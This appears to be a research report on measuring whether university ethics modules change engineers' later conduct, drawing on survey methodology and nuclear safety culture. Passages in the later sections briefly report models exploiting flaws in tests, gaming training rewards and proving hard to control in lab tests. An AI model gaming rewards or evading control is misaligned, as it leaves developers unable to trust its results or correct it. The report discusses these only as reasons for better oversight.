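Most researchers ask people about their conduct because watching them is expensive. Crean and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Sarauw in which 93% of participants believed they were honest and trustworthy, yet 73% admitted to recently lying or cheating. A survey with only the first question would have been very misleading.

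Ethics teaching can make social desirability bias worse, because students learn which answers sound good. Watching students doesn't fully solve the problem if they know they are being watched. Schwitzgebel and colleagues criticize two earlier laboratory studies in which students knew that professors at their own university were observing them. Students who had taken ethics may simply have had a clearer idea of what the professors hoped to see.

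Attitude surveys also leave many students no room to improve. Before Northeastern's modules, 64% of the students in the study by Kopec and colleagues already agreed as strongly as possible that designers should consider the moral implications of each choice. The average rose only from 4.57 to 4.65 out of 5. Before the modules, 25% had agreed as strongly that all technology design involves values at several points, and that average rose from 3.87 to 4.21. The modules may have taught the second idea better, or agreement with the first may already have been too high to rise much.

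Kopec and colleagues suggest a seven-point scale, which would help a little. But if most people sincerely agree with a statement before any teaching, their answers can't do much to identify who will act on it. A question that involves a trade-off might work better, such as how many weeks a team should delay a launch to fix a biased model.

### How far conduct follows intentions

Even honest answers about future behavior are an imperfect guide to it, because people often fail to do what they intend. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior changed by 0.36, a little over half as much. If half the untreated people did what the researchers encouraged, a change of 0.36 would mean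 that roughly 64% of the treated people did it.

Later reviews found varying amounts of behavior change. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, report that 25 experiments on exercise and healthy eating had results similar to Webb and Sheeran's, with changes of 0.64 in intentions and 0.41 in behavior. In 11 experiments on exercise alone, however, intentions rose by 0.45 and exercise by only 0.15. Results look somewhat better for experiments on attitudes. Conner and Norman report that in the experiments Sheeran, Maki and colleagues gathered for *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, 87 treatments aimed at attitudes shifted them by 0.47 and behavior by 0.38.

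Toronto's modules raised students' interest and confidence by about 0.6 standard deviations, but they probably changed conduct by much less than the 0.3 or so that Webb and Sheeran's ratio would predict. The experiments behind that ratio mostly concerned intentions to do one particular thing, whereas Toronto's survey measured interest and confidence in general. Conner and Norman also report that intentions predict behavior less well when the goal is difficult or conflicts with other goals. Objecting to a profitable product is difficult, and it conflicts with wanting a promotion. The link between intentions and behavior is also weaker among people in deprived circumstances, perhaps because they have less time and money to carry out their plans. It may be weaker, too, for an engineer who can't afford to lose her job.

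Intentions also have to last to predict behavior well. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intentions and behavior was 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and 0.27 among those whose intentions changed more. Students' attitudes after a module may be less stable. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* describes a 2023 study of Toronto's modules in which students' scores dropped between semesters, although another module could raise them again.

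But a module may change what students later do even if a survey finds no change in their attitudes. Webb and Sheeran found another 15 experiments in which the treatment hardly affected intentions (0.07), yet behavior still changed by 0.20. People may have become more confident that they could do the thing, or started doing it without much thought. A module could work the same way if it gave students a habit, such as always asking where a dataset came from.

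### Losing touch with graduates

Researchers lose many students even before graduation. After a single semester, Northeastern had usable pairs of surveys from fewer than half of its students. Howland, Kim and Jesiek's team interviewed 111 first-year students at four universities but only 33 of them again as seniors for *Senior Engineering Students' Reflection on Their Learning of Ethics and Morality* (2022). None of the 33 came from Arizona State, because too many of its participants had dropped out.

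Teachers can raise response rates by offering course credit. At Riverside, 90% of the eligible students filled in Schwitzgebel's questionnaire for a little extra credit. A university can't offer credit to someone who graduated five years ago. It could pay graduates to respond, but it would still have to find them, and those who reply may be the ones who remember the subject fondly.

### Separating the module from the employer

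Graduates who respond to a survey will have learned about ethics from many sources. The seniors whom Howland and colleagues interviewed mentioned coursework (24 of 33) and their families (22) almost as often as internships. Asking graduates which influence mattered most doesn't settle the question. In an alumni survey that Howland and colleagues cite, about two-thirds said a service-learning program at Purdue had helped them recognize ethical issues at work. They may be right, but nobody knows how well they would have recognized those issues without the program.

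Random assignment would solve much of this problem, since graduates with and without a module should come from similar families and, if the module doesn't affect their job choices, have similar employers. But the module might affect those choices. Comparing graduates within the same company, as the study of investment advisers did, would remove the influence of different managers, but it would also hide any benefit from the module leading students to choose better companies.

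A module that improved job choices could look harmful. If it persuaded some students to avoid companies with a record of abusing personal data, they would meet fewer serious problems at work and have fewer occasions to object. A survey that counts objections would score them below classmates who joined those companies and complained.

### How many graduates a study would need

Ethical problems are rare enough that a follow-up study has to be very large. Suppose that 25% of graduates meet an ethical problem during the study period and half of them act on it, which is 12.5% of all graduates. If modules raise the share who act from 50% to 60% of those who meet a problem, the share of all graduates who act rises by only 2.5 percentage points, to 15%.

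The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The share of people who act is p₁ = 0.125 without modules and p₂ = 0.15 with them. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the study's power, its chance of detecting a real effect of this size, at 80%. The study therefore needs about 2,970 people per group. If only 40% of graduates answer, researchers have to contact about 7,430 per group, or nearly 15,000 in total. Harvard's program, by comparison, had reached 9,500 students in its first six years.

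An increase from 50% to 60% is equivalent to about 0.25 standard deviations. That is less than the average change in Webb and Sheeran's experiments but still generous for two class sessions taken years earlier. The required number depends heavily on such assumptions:

| Assumed effect of modules | Action among all graduates | Answers needed per group | Graduates to contact per group |
|---|---|---|---|
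| 60% of those who meet a problem act, up from 50% | 12.5% to 15% | 2,970 | 7,430 |
| 56% act, the equivalent of the 0.15 in the exercise experiments | 12.5% to 14% | 8,010 | 20,000 |
| 60% act, and 30% of graduates recognize a problem instead of 25% | 12.5% to 18% | 670 | 1,670 |

The last row is encouraging. Modules seem most likely to improve noticing, and the effect of a module that improved both noticing and acting would be much easier to detect.

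These figures assume that students' results are independent, but universities teach modules to whole classes. Classmates share a teacher and a discussion, so their later answers will tend to be similar, and each extra classmate adds less information. To allow for this, researchers multiply the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per class and ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how similar classmates' answers are.

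The Riverside study gives a rough idea of ρ. The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% to 59%, depending on which teaching assistant led their discussion of it. The published statistics on students' combined attitude scores imply a ρ of about 0.02. If 40 students from each class of 100 answer the follow-up, the multiplier is 1 + 39 × 0.02, or 1.78. The follow-up study then needs about 5,290 answers per group, which means contacting 13,200 graduates from 132 classes with the module and the same number from 132 classes without it.

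Larger classes don't help a study much. If the correlation between classmates' outcomes (ρ) is 0.02, even an enormous class gives no more information than 50 unrelated students would, so a study needs at least 60 classes per group, whatever their size. The 0.02 comes from a measure of opinions about meat among students taught by nine teaching assistants, and the figure for conduct at work could be higher or lower.

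A larger sample also doesn't correct survey bias, and would make researchers more confident in a wrong result. Suppose the modules have no effect, so that 12.5% of both groups act. If one in 35 of the module graduates who did nothing claims to have acted, the survey will show 15% for module graduates, a false effect of 2.5 percentage points. About the same false effect appears if everyone answers truthfully but 50% of the module graduates who acted reply, compared with 40% of everyone else.

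### Counting action only among those who noticed

It seems natural to ask about action only if someone has noticed a problem, as Padiyath and colleagues did. But if training helps people notice problems, those who notice them with training are a different group from those who notice them without it. In this invented example, the module does nothing but good:

| | Without module | With module |
|---|---|---|
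| Graduates | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Noticed an obvious problem | 200 | 200 |
| Acted on an obvious problem | 120 | 120 |
| Noticed only a subtle problem | 0 | 100 |
| Acted on a subtle problem | 0 | 30 |
| Acted, as a share of those who noticed | 60% | 50% |
| Acted, as a share of all graduates | 12% | 15% |

Thirty more people act, but the share of people who act after noticing a problem falls from 60% to 50%. A researcher who looked only at people who noticed a problem would conclude that the module had made graduates more timid. If the extra problems were trivial, that share would rise instead.

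Selecting people by something the treatment may have changed can cause what statisticians call post-treatment bias. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) warn that researchers often introduce this bias without realizing it, for example by dropping some participants or adjusting for variables that the treatment affected.

Coppock (2019) discusses a similar case from political science. Researchers emailed American election officials to ask about voting rules, using either Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were. But the officials who ignored Latino names may have been the least friendly ones, in which case the replies to Latino names would seem friendlier than if every official had answered.

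The simplest remedy is to measure the share of all graduates who acted, counting those who noticed nothing as not having acted. In the example, this correctly shows a rise from 12% to 15%. But it can't show whether the module made graduates better at noticing problems or more willing to act on them, and it counts false alarms as successes. Researchers can avoid both weaknesses by giving everyone the same problem, as the password experiments did, because then they know how many people had something to notice.

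### Randomly assigning course sections

Many large courses divide students into sections, so a department could randomly assign some sections an ethics module and others a technical session of the same length. Riverside's researchers made matched discussion groups look identical in the enrollment system to limit students' ability to choose between them, but they couldn't control everything, partly because they needed to keep the goodwill of instructors and staff.

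If a program already has its modules, the teaching costs little extra. The expense is in coordinating enough sections, and few departments could supply 132 of each kind without help from other universities. Researchers should also assign teachers at random, rather than letting them choose their topics as Riverside did.

A department can easily defend withholding a module of unproven value, especially where most students would never have had one. Giving it to the comparison sections at the end of term is fairer, but leaves no comparison group for a study of later careers. The department has to either withhold the module, give it late, or promise the comparison students something else, such as access to the materials after the study.

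The most likely bias is toward finding no effect, because students in the comparison group can pick up the material from other students or in other courses. Northeastern's five courses with modules had 462 enrollments but only 431 different students, so some students had modules in more than one course. If a fifth of the comparison group gets a similar module elsewhere, the difference between the groups shrinks by a fifth and the required sample grows by more than half.

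Researchers should also keep absent students in the analysis. Schwitzgebel and colleagues left out 174 students who missed the discussion. The teaching assistants had emailed the readings beforehand, so some students may have stayed away because of the topic. Dropping them risks the same bias as counting only people who noticed a problem.

A department may also want to know whether modules work better for students who already care about ethics. Asking students about their views just before the module may change how they respond to it, and asking afterwards may pick up the module's effect. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyze these two problems in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. A few questions in a general survey at admission, a year or more before the module, would largely avoid both.

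### Introducing modules in stages

A university that plans to add ethics modules to all its core courses could choose the order at random. If four of 20 courses add a module each year, researchers can compare the courses that have one with those that don't yet. This is easy to justify ethically because staff can rarely introduce 20 modules at once, and it adds little to the teaching budget. However, someone has to collect data for years and turn down professors who want to go first.

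The main danger is that outside conditions change during the study. Students who take the later courses will graduate into a different job market and may have read about different scandals. Comparing courses within the same year reduces this problem. But a computing student takes many of the 20 courses, so after a couple of years nearly everyone will have had some modules, and the study will be comparing students who had three modules with students who had five.

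Introducing ethics modules at different times at different universities would keep students who take them apart from those who don't for longer. A funder that supports new programs at 30 universities could randomly choose which ones start first, then compare graduates from the same years. But universities differ a lot in their students and in the employers who recruit there, so even 30 might be too few to detect a modest effect on conduct.

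### Rating later projects

Researchers can get an answer much sooner by looking at students' work in a later technical course. Dougherty lists transfer to later courses among the questions the field could now study. A version of the password experiments would work here, with an incomplete specification and raters who don't know which students took the module.

This design needs far fewer people because every participant faces the problem. Detecting an increase from 50% to 60% takes about 385 students per group instead of 2,970. If 20 students come from each section and ρ is again 0.02, it takes about 530 per group. Two raters spending half an hour each on 1,060 projects would need 1,060 hours, which is a lot of work, but an ordinary research grant could cover it.

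The test involves some deception, since students don't know what the raters are looking for. Researchers should get approval from an ethics board, use invented data so that a bad design harms nobody, keep the ratings out of students' grades, and explain the study afterwards. Students should also be able to withdraw their work.

Raters may guess who took the module if a report uses many words like "stakeholder", so they should judge the product separately from any written explanation. If students work in teams, one trained member may influence the rest, so researchers should assign whole teams to the module or the comparison group and count each team as one unit. The larger limitation is that a course project has no impatient client or manager. A good result would show that students can use what they learned without a reminder, which no module study has shown so far. They might still give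 in under pressure at work.

### Using workplace records

Employers' records could show how engineers act under that pressure. Many technology companies keep comments on proposed code, reports of faults, and requests for privacy or ethics reviews. With permission, researchers could link these to a list of who took a module. However, these records are private, unlike the misconduct records in the study of investment advisers.

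Getting private records is slow even when they are harmless. Schwitzgebel and colleagues went through a lengthy approval process with Oracle, which held the campus restaurants' sales data. They also had to match purchases from two databases whose clocks were out of sync. Only about a third of Riverside students used their cards to buy food on campus. A software company would have far more to lose by releasing its engineers' objections to its products, and its lawyers would probably insist on strict limits.

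The risk to employees is more serious. Schwitzgebel and colleagues examined students' purchases without telling them. They replaced names with codes and argued that people don't expect much privacy for a meal that the cashier and passersby can see. That argument doesn't apply to an engineer who has complained about her boss. Researchers would need her consent and would have to make sure that her employer could not use the study to identify her.

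The records would also be incomplete in ways that could mislead. Companies proud of their culture are the most likely to cooperate, and graduates who care about ethics may be the most likely to consent. An engineer who persuades her manager in an unrecorded conversation would look as if she had done nothing. A company where people trust the reporting system may have more complaints on file than one where they are afraid to use it.

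Researchers could reduce some of these problems by asking every student for consent before randomly assigning them to groups, so that the module can't influence who agrees. They could then combine the records with a short yearly survey, but asking about a behavior can change it. Conner and Norman cite studies in which asking people about the regret they might feel changed how well their intentions predicted visits to a sports center or attendance at cervical screening. A yearly question about ethical problems would remind both groups to look for them, which could make the module's effect look smaller. Sending the survey to only a random half of each group would show how much difference the reminder makes.

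## What the results imply for safety culture among machine learning engineers

Nuclear operators, miners and nurses have to notice hazards, report them and get managers to act, as software engineers do. Researchers have studied nuclear plants, mines and hospitals for decades. Much of their research concerns safety culture, the shared beliefs and practices that determine how an organization treats hazards, including whether people report problems and whether anyone listens. This research can help predict what an ethics module would add for machine learning engineers, although applying findings from workplaces such as oil rigs to AI laboratories takes several steps of inference.

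### Safety culture after Chernobyl

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor explosion. The nuclear industry began using the term without agreeing on its meaning, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). Under that definition, a plant has a safety culture if its organization and the attitudes of its people ensure that safety issues get the attention they deserve, as "an overriding priority". The group divided safety culture into the framework that managers have to provide and the response of staff at every level.

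The framework begins with management commitment, which the group described using signs an inspector could check. A committed company has a written policy that safety overrides production and schedules when necessary. It employs enough experienced people that nobody has to rush, and it doesn't base rewards on output alone. An independent unit examines safety practices and reports to senior management, and the board discusses safety regularly.

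Managers also have to make it normal for staff to report their own mistakes without being punished, and they should treat most mistakes as useful experience. The group still wanted discipline for gross negligence and repeated failings, but not in a form that would lead people to hide errors.

Learning from incidents means that managers analyze significant events with the staff involved and later check that someone has corrected the cause. At a good plant, people also report errors that had no apparent consequences, because the same error could do harm next time.

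Staff contribute what the group called a questioning attitude. Before a task, they ask whether they understand it, what could go wrong and what would follow if it did. This is the part of safety culture closest to an ethics module, because stakeholder analysis is also a set of questions to ask before starting work, though about people and values instead of faults.

The group expected most organizations to respond, "But this is what we do already", so it added a long list of questions they could use to examine themselves.

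### How it differs from individual ethics

Individual ethics concerns what a person ought to do, while safety culture also concerns whether the organization makes people likely to do it and whether doing it has any effect.

The 1986 report on Chernobyl put most of the blame on the operators, who had brought the reactor into a dangerous state. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993) updated those findings with later information and gave more weight to the reactor's design. *Much ado about safety culture* (2006) quotes the 1993 report's conclusion that safety culture had been deficient at the plant and throughout the Soviet organizations that designed, operated and regulated reactors. According to an account in *Chernobyl*, an article by the consultancy Aerossurance, the operators had not violated certain vital policies because nobody had set any, and nobody had told their organization how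 hazardous this type of reactor was at low power. More conscientious operators would still have lacked that information.

Suppose a machine learning engineer finds that a model passed a test by exploiting a flaw in the test, and she fixes the flaw without telling anyone. She has done nothing unethical, and an ethics module might not have led her to see an ethical issue. In an organization with a good safety culture, she would also report the flaw, because other teams' tests might have it too and she would expect her manager to be glad she reported it.

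The advisory group also wrote that individuals "carry heavy responsibility", and that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. The foreword to a later report, IAEA (2002), treats the workforce's commitment as just as important as engineered safeguards and formal management systems.

In machine learning, safety culture applies most easily to harms that nearly everyone in the company wants to prevent, such as leaking medical records or losing control of a model. Everyone at a nuclear plant agrees that a meltdown would be terrible, so it makes sense for safety to override production. But engineers disagree about what makes a hiring model fair and about whether to do military work, and a company can't let every such concern override its other aims.

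### What safety training achieves

High-hazard industries have tested their training more thoroughly than universities have tested ethics modules. *Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods* (Burke, Sarpy and colleagues, 2006) combined 95 studies with 20,991 participants and sorted the training into three levels of engagement. Lectures, pamphlets and videos were the least engaging, followed by programmed instruction and feedback. The most engaging were hands-on training and behavioral modeling, in which trainees watch someone demonstrate a task and then practice it.

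Workers learned more from more engaging safety training, and their accidents, injuries and illnesses fell further. *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)* reports that Burke and colleagues considered the most engaging methods about three times more effective than the least engaging. The results for how people worked were more mixed, since even lectures and videos improved it meaningfully.

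If this carries over to ethics teaching, departments should spend less time lecturing. Toronto's students argue for an assigned stakeholder, which is more active than a lecture but doesn't give them practice in talking to a manager. A closer equivalent of hands-on training would have students watch an experienced engineer raise a concern, then try it themselves with someone playing an impatient boss.

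The studies in this analysis were quasi-experimental, so some workers with better training may also have had better employers. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) included only randomized trials, 22 in all, published between 1996 and 2007. They gave strong evidence that training changes what workers do, but insufficient evidence that it prevents injuries or illness. Robson and colleagues recommended that employers continue the training but not expect large effects on health.

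Safety+Health's *How effective is OHS training on worker behavior, health?* also reports that there were too few studies to tell whether one highly engaging session works better than one less engaging session, which is the comparison a department with a short module would most want.

Both reviews report more encouraging results for conduct than the research on ethics teaching does, but safety training has advantages over an ethics module. Workers usually take it while they have the job, and their employer presumably wants them to use it. A welder who wears a mask also protects himself, whereas an engineer who checks a model for bias, perhaps years after the class, mostly protects strangers.

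### Knowledge, motivation and workplace climate

A company can train people well and still give them little reason to use the training. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined research on what predicts safe conduct, such as wearing protective equipment and reporting hazards. One predictor was safety climate, meaning workers' perceptions of how their organization treats safety. Researchers can measure these perceptions with a questionnaire more easily than they can measure a whole culture.

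The table shows the average correlations, adjusted for unreliable measurement. A negative number in the last column means fewer accidents and injuries.

| Predictor | Safe conduct | Accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | 0.61 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Safety motivation | 0.57 | Too few studies |
| Climate, as each worker sees it | 0.49 | −0.14 |
| Climate, as a work group sees it | 0.51 | −0.39 |

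Knowledge and motivation, which a course might improve, were the strongest predictors of safe conduct, and safety climate was almost as strong. The order seems to reverse for accidents. Groups with a better safety climate had clearly fewer accidents, but workers who knew more about safety did not have significantly fewer than their colleagues.

The results in the last column can't show that a good climate prevents more accidents than good knowledge. Accidents are rare, so whether a particular worker has one is largely luck. Luck partly averages out over a group, so correlations tend to be larger for groups than for individuals. Among individuals, climate predicted accidents barely better than knowledge did, and the figure for knowledge came from only 461 people.

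Self-reports are another weakness. In the research on individual workers' views of climate, 92% of the measures of conduct and accidents came from the workers themselves. The results for groups are more solid, because groups with a better climate also had fewer accidents in medical and official records (−0.42). But most of the studies measured everything at about the same time, so some groups may have rated their climate badly because they had just had an accident.

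Climate was somewhat more strongly associated with voluntary safety behavior (0.59 among individuals) than with compliance with rules (0.48), although the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, climate may matter especially for raising ethical concerns, which employers seldom require.

In Christian and colleagues' model, a good safety climate increases workers' knowledge and motivation, which then affect how safely they work, and the data supported this. If machine learning teams are similar, a module could supply some of the knowledge, while the employer would largely determine whether engineers added to it and wanted to use it. This is an inference from studies of other workplaces, such as factories, hospitals, mines and oil platforms.

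### Students entering the field

Goldenkoff and Cech interviewed master's students about to enter the field, and two-thirds were eager for more training in AI ethics and in handling difficult situations at work. One student realized during the interview that she didn't know how to respond to an ethical dilemma, and named whistleblowing among the skills she lacked.

Other students expected human resources, lawyers or regulators to deal with ethics. One said her undergraduate program had taught her that a good engineer only needed to be technically good, and that "the legal team" handled the rest. Another said he would be furious to pay for an ethics class. A module might change the first student's view by showing her which decisions lawyers never see. The second student would probably need to see that the material made him better at his job.

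Not all of these students will work on AI. They came from one university, and only about 12% of those invited took part. The invitation described a study of engineering education, which should have reduced self-selection by people interested in ethics. About three-quarters had grown up mainly outside the United States, so many may depend on a work visa if they stay, which would make reporting an employer riskier.

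Knowing how to report a problem is also less useful if reporting it damages an engineer's reputation. In a pilot survey described in Cech and Finelli's *Training Watchdog Engineers*, half of the employed engineers agreed that raising concerns about diversity undermines an engineer's credibility. Universities can't do much about this, because it depends on the workplace climate.

### When AI systems write the code

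The work these students are preparing for is changing. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so engineers there make fewer of the small choices involved in writing it. They exercise judgment when they describe a task, choose the tests and rewards for a model, review the results and decide what to release.

Choosing a reward is a good example. Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and that more capable models become better at gaming those rewards. An engineer who sets a reward has to ask how a model could score well without doing what she wants. The nuclear industry's question, "What can go wrong?", would be useful here, whether or not she thinks of it as ethics.

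Ethics teaching could become more valuable as engineers use AI systems to write code. One engineer's instructions can now shape far more code than she could write herself, so leaving privacy out of them could affect more people. Prompts during work strongly affected human programmers, and with AI systems, engineers write the prompts.

AI coding tools could also make it less effective for graduates to refuse to build a harmful feature, as their teachers hope they will, because a manager can give the task to an AI system instead. Both effects are inferences from how the work is organized, since most of the experiments on developers' decisions predate these tools. But departments could already have students write a specification for an AI system, then review the resulting program for harms that the specification failed to rule out.

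### Doubts inside the laboratories

Many engineers at the companies that build the strongest models have already noticed safety problems. In November 2026, after staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI had resigned over safety, Mills reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

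OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if this hurt its own interests, and it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. It also argued that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility starts in training and includes how its staff use models.

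The people who spoke to Mills may not be typical, and the report gives no estimate of how many of their colleagues agree. Still, it suggests that teaching engineers to notice risks is not these companies' most urgent need. In the IAEA's terms, the staff already have a questioning attitude and are unsure about management commitment. Employees can probably at least discuss safety at work, since so many people know about the debates. If Anthropic's delay happened as described, managers also let a safety concern override a schedule, which is the kind of evidence the nuclear advisers looked for.

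Engineers at a hospital supplier or an advertising company are less likely to have colleagues who work on safety full-time, and an ethics module might be the only time anyone has asked them to think about who a model could harm.

### Measures that act at work

Unlike a module, several other measures apply while people are doing the work, or soon after something goes wrong.

*ESR* (2021) describes the first year of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which researchers had to complete before they could receive money from a major AI funding program. They wrote about their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them, and a panel responded. The panel's main purpose is to help researchers design ethics into a project, though it can also decline to recommend one for funding. It reviewed 41 proposals that year and most often raised concerns about harms to minority groups, a lack of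 diverse stakeholders, harmful uses of the technology, and unrepresentative data.

Of the researchers in the evaluation, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design. This is self-reported, and they may have wanted to sound cooperative. Nobody compared their projects with similar ones that had no review. Still, they were asked about an actual project rather than their attitudes. Modules often rely on people remembering to consider ethics, whereas the review makes it a condition of funding.

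Ethics teaching and review can work together. *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (2020) describes a four-year doctoral program for AI researchers with three lecture courses that cover data governance and ethics. Halfway through their second year, students present an ethics impact assessment of their own research to their supervisors and classmates. They therefore apply the material to work they care about, soon after learning it, and in front of people who can suggest changes. The paper also includes two students' reflections on their training, but these are not a test of whether it changed anyone's research.

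California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state and bars them from retaliating against certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks. These rules resemble two parts of safety culture, learning from incidents and reporting without punishment. But the law is aimed at catastrophes, so a bank engineer who finds that a lending model is biased would have to rely on other laws.

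Federal policy depends more on promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement from September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the agreement's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. In October, the government's new AI task force told the laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

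Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timeline for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

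The nuclear advisers recommended much the same in 1991, when they called for independent safety units, outside experts and regular attention from the board. However, the AI companies' commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the five deadlines concerns protection for employees who report a problem, which is the part that would help most if executives ignored the safety team.

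| Measure | When it acts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics module | Often years before the decision | Gives the engineer no authority at work |
| Required review of proposals | Before the project gets its money | Covers only projects that need the funding |
| Whistleblower protection | After someone finds a serious danger | Helps only people who know about it and whom it covers |
| Incident reporting | After something goes wrong | Depends on someone recognizing the incident |
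| Safety teams and auditors | During development | Voluntary, with no date for completed audits |

### What modules could add

Most of the measures in the table depend on people who can use them. Someone has to realize that an event matters before they can report it, and an auditor learns more from engineers who can explain what worries them. Teaching could help in three ways, although no study has tested whether any of them improves safety at an AI company.

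Ethics modules can give engineers a shared vocabulary. An engineer who knows that two definitions of fairness can conflict may be able to tell a reviewer exactly what a model does badly, instead of saying that it feels wrong. Modules could also borrow terms from safety engineering, such as "near miss" for an error that happened to do no damage. A vocabulary is more useful when most of the team knows it, which is a reason to teach every student and not just those who choose an elective.

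Courses could also have students practice speaking up. The safety-training research supports active practice in general, but the trials mostly taught people to take physical precautions or handle hazards, and disagreeing with a manager is a different skill. Discussing such disagreements in class might also help students who misjudge how concerned their peers are, a mistake that *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* suggests is common.

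Knowledge of reporting routes is the easiest of the three to teach. An instructor could explain in a few minutes whom SB 53 protects, what a company's safety team does, and why an engineer should get legal advice before giving documents to a journalist. But the details differ between states and employers and change quickly. A student who took a module in 2024 would not have learned about SB 53, which took effect in 2026. Employers would have to keep their engineers' knowledge current, and a company with a lot to hide has little reason to do this well.

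A module can't supply time to investigate a problem, a manager who listens, or protection from dismissal. Engineers' limited power therefore puts a ceiling on what teaching can achieve, and a simple calculation shows how the two interact. Suppose eight engineers are building a model with a serious flaw, and each has a 10% chance of raising it. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.10)⁸ = 0.57, or 57%

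If a module increased each engineer's chance to 13%, the team's chance would rise to 67%. The manager also has to act on the concern, so the table multiplies these figures by the chance that this happens. All the inputs are invented.

| Each engineer's chance of speaking up | Flaw fixed if the manager acts 20% of the time | Flaw fixed if the manager acts 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 23% |
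| 13% | 13% | 27% |

In this example, a more responsive manager helps much more than a module does. But the module also adds more under that manager, about four percentage points instead of two, which suggests that teaching and workplace measures are complements. The calculation assumes that engineers decide independently. But teammates share a boss and a deadline, so they are likely to speak up or keep quiet together, and the chance that at least one speaks up is lower than calculated here.

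### Whether to spend on modules first

The case for starting with modules is partly practical, since they are cheap and a university can introduce them without waiting for a legislature or a company. Voluntary commitments can lapse when a government or chief executive changes, but graduates take what they have learned with them when they change employers. Modules also reach engineers who will work at the thousands of companies outside the White House agreement.

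Ethics modules also reach future managers, auditors and regulators. This matters because the failures behind Chernobyl extended to the organizations that designed and regulated the reactors. The outside auditors AI companies are hiring might do better audits if they had practiced looking for the people a system could harm when they were students. Nobody has measured this benefit, and a study that counted only engineers' objections would miss it.

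The case against ethics modules is that they address the part of the problem that seems least urgent at the leading laboratories, where staff are already worried. The evidence that modules change conduct at work is also weak. Even in occupational safety, where the evidence that training changes behavior is strong, Robson and colleagues could not establish that it reduces injuries. Companies and governments might also treat teaching as a substitute for more expensive measures, and graduates who speak up could lose their jobs.

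An AI company that wants to prevent harm should begin with its own incentives and reporting system, because its engineers can already name problems that nobody has fixed. A government has similar reasons to start with whistleblower protection and incident reporting, which only it can enforce. Ethics modules funded by either would be slow to have an effect, because today's first-year students won't be making important decisions for years.

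A university can't pass a whistleblower law or change how a laboratory pays its managers, but it could require an ethics review of student projects, as the doctoral program does, and use some of the module's time to prepare students for it. The review would give students a reason to apply the lesson immediately, and their revised project plans would give the department better evidence than a survey of whether the teaching had worked.
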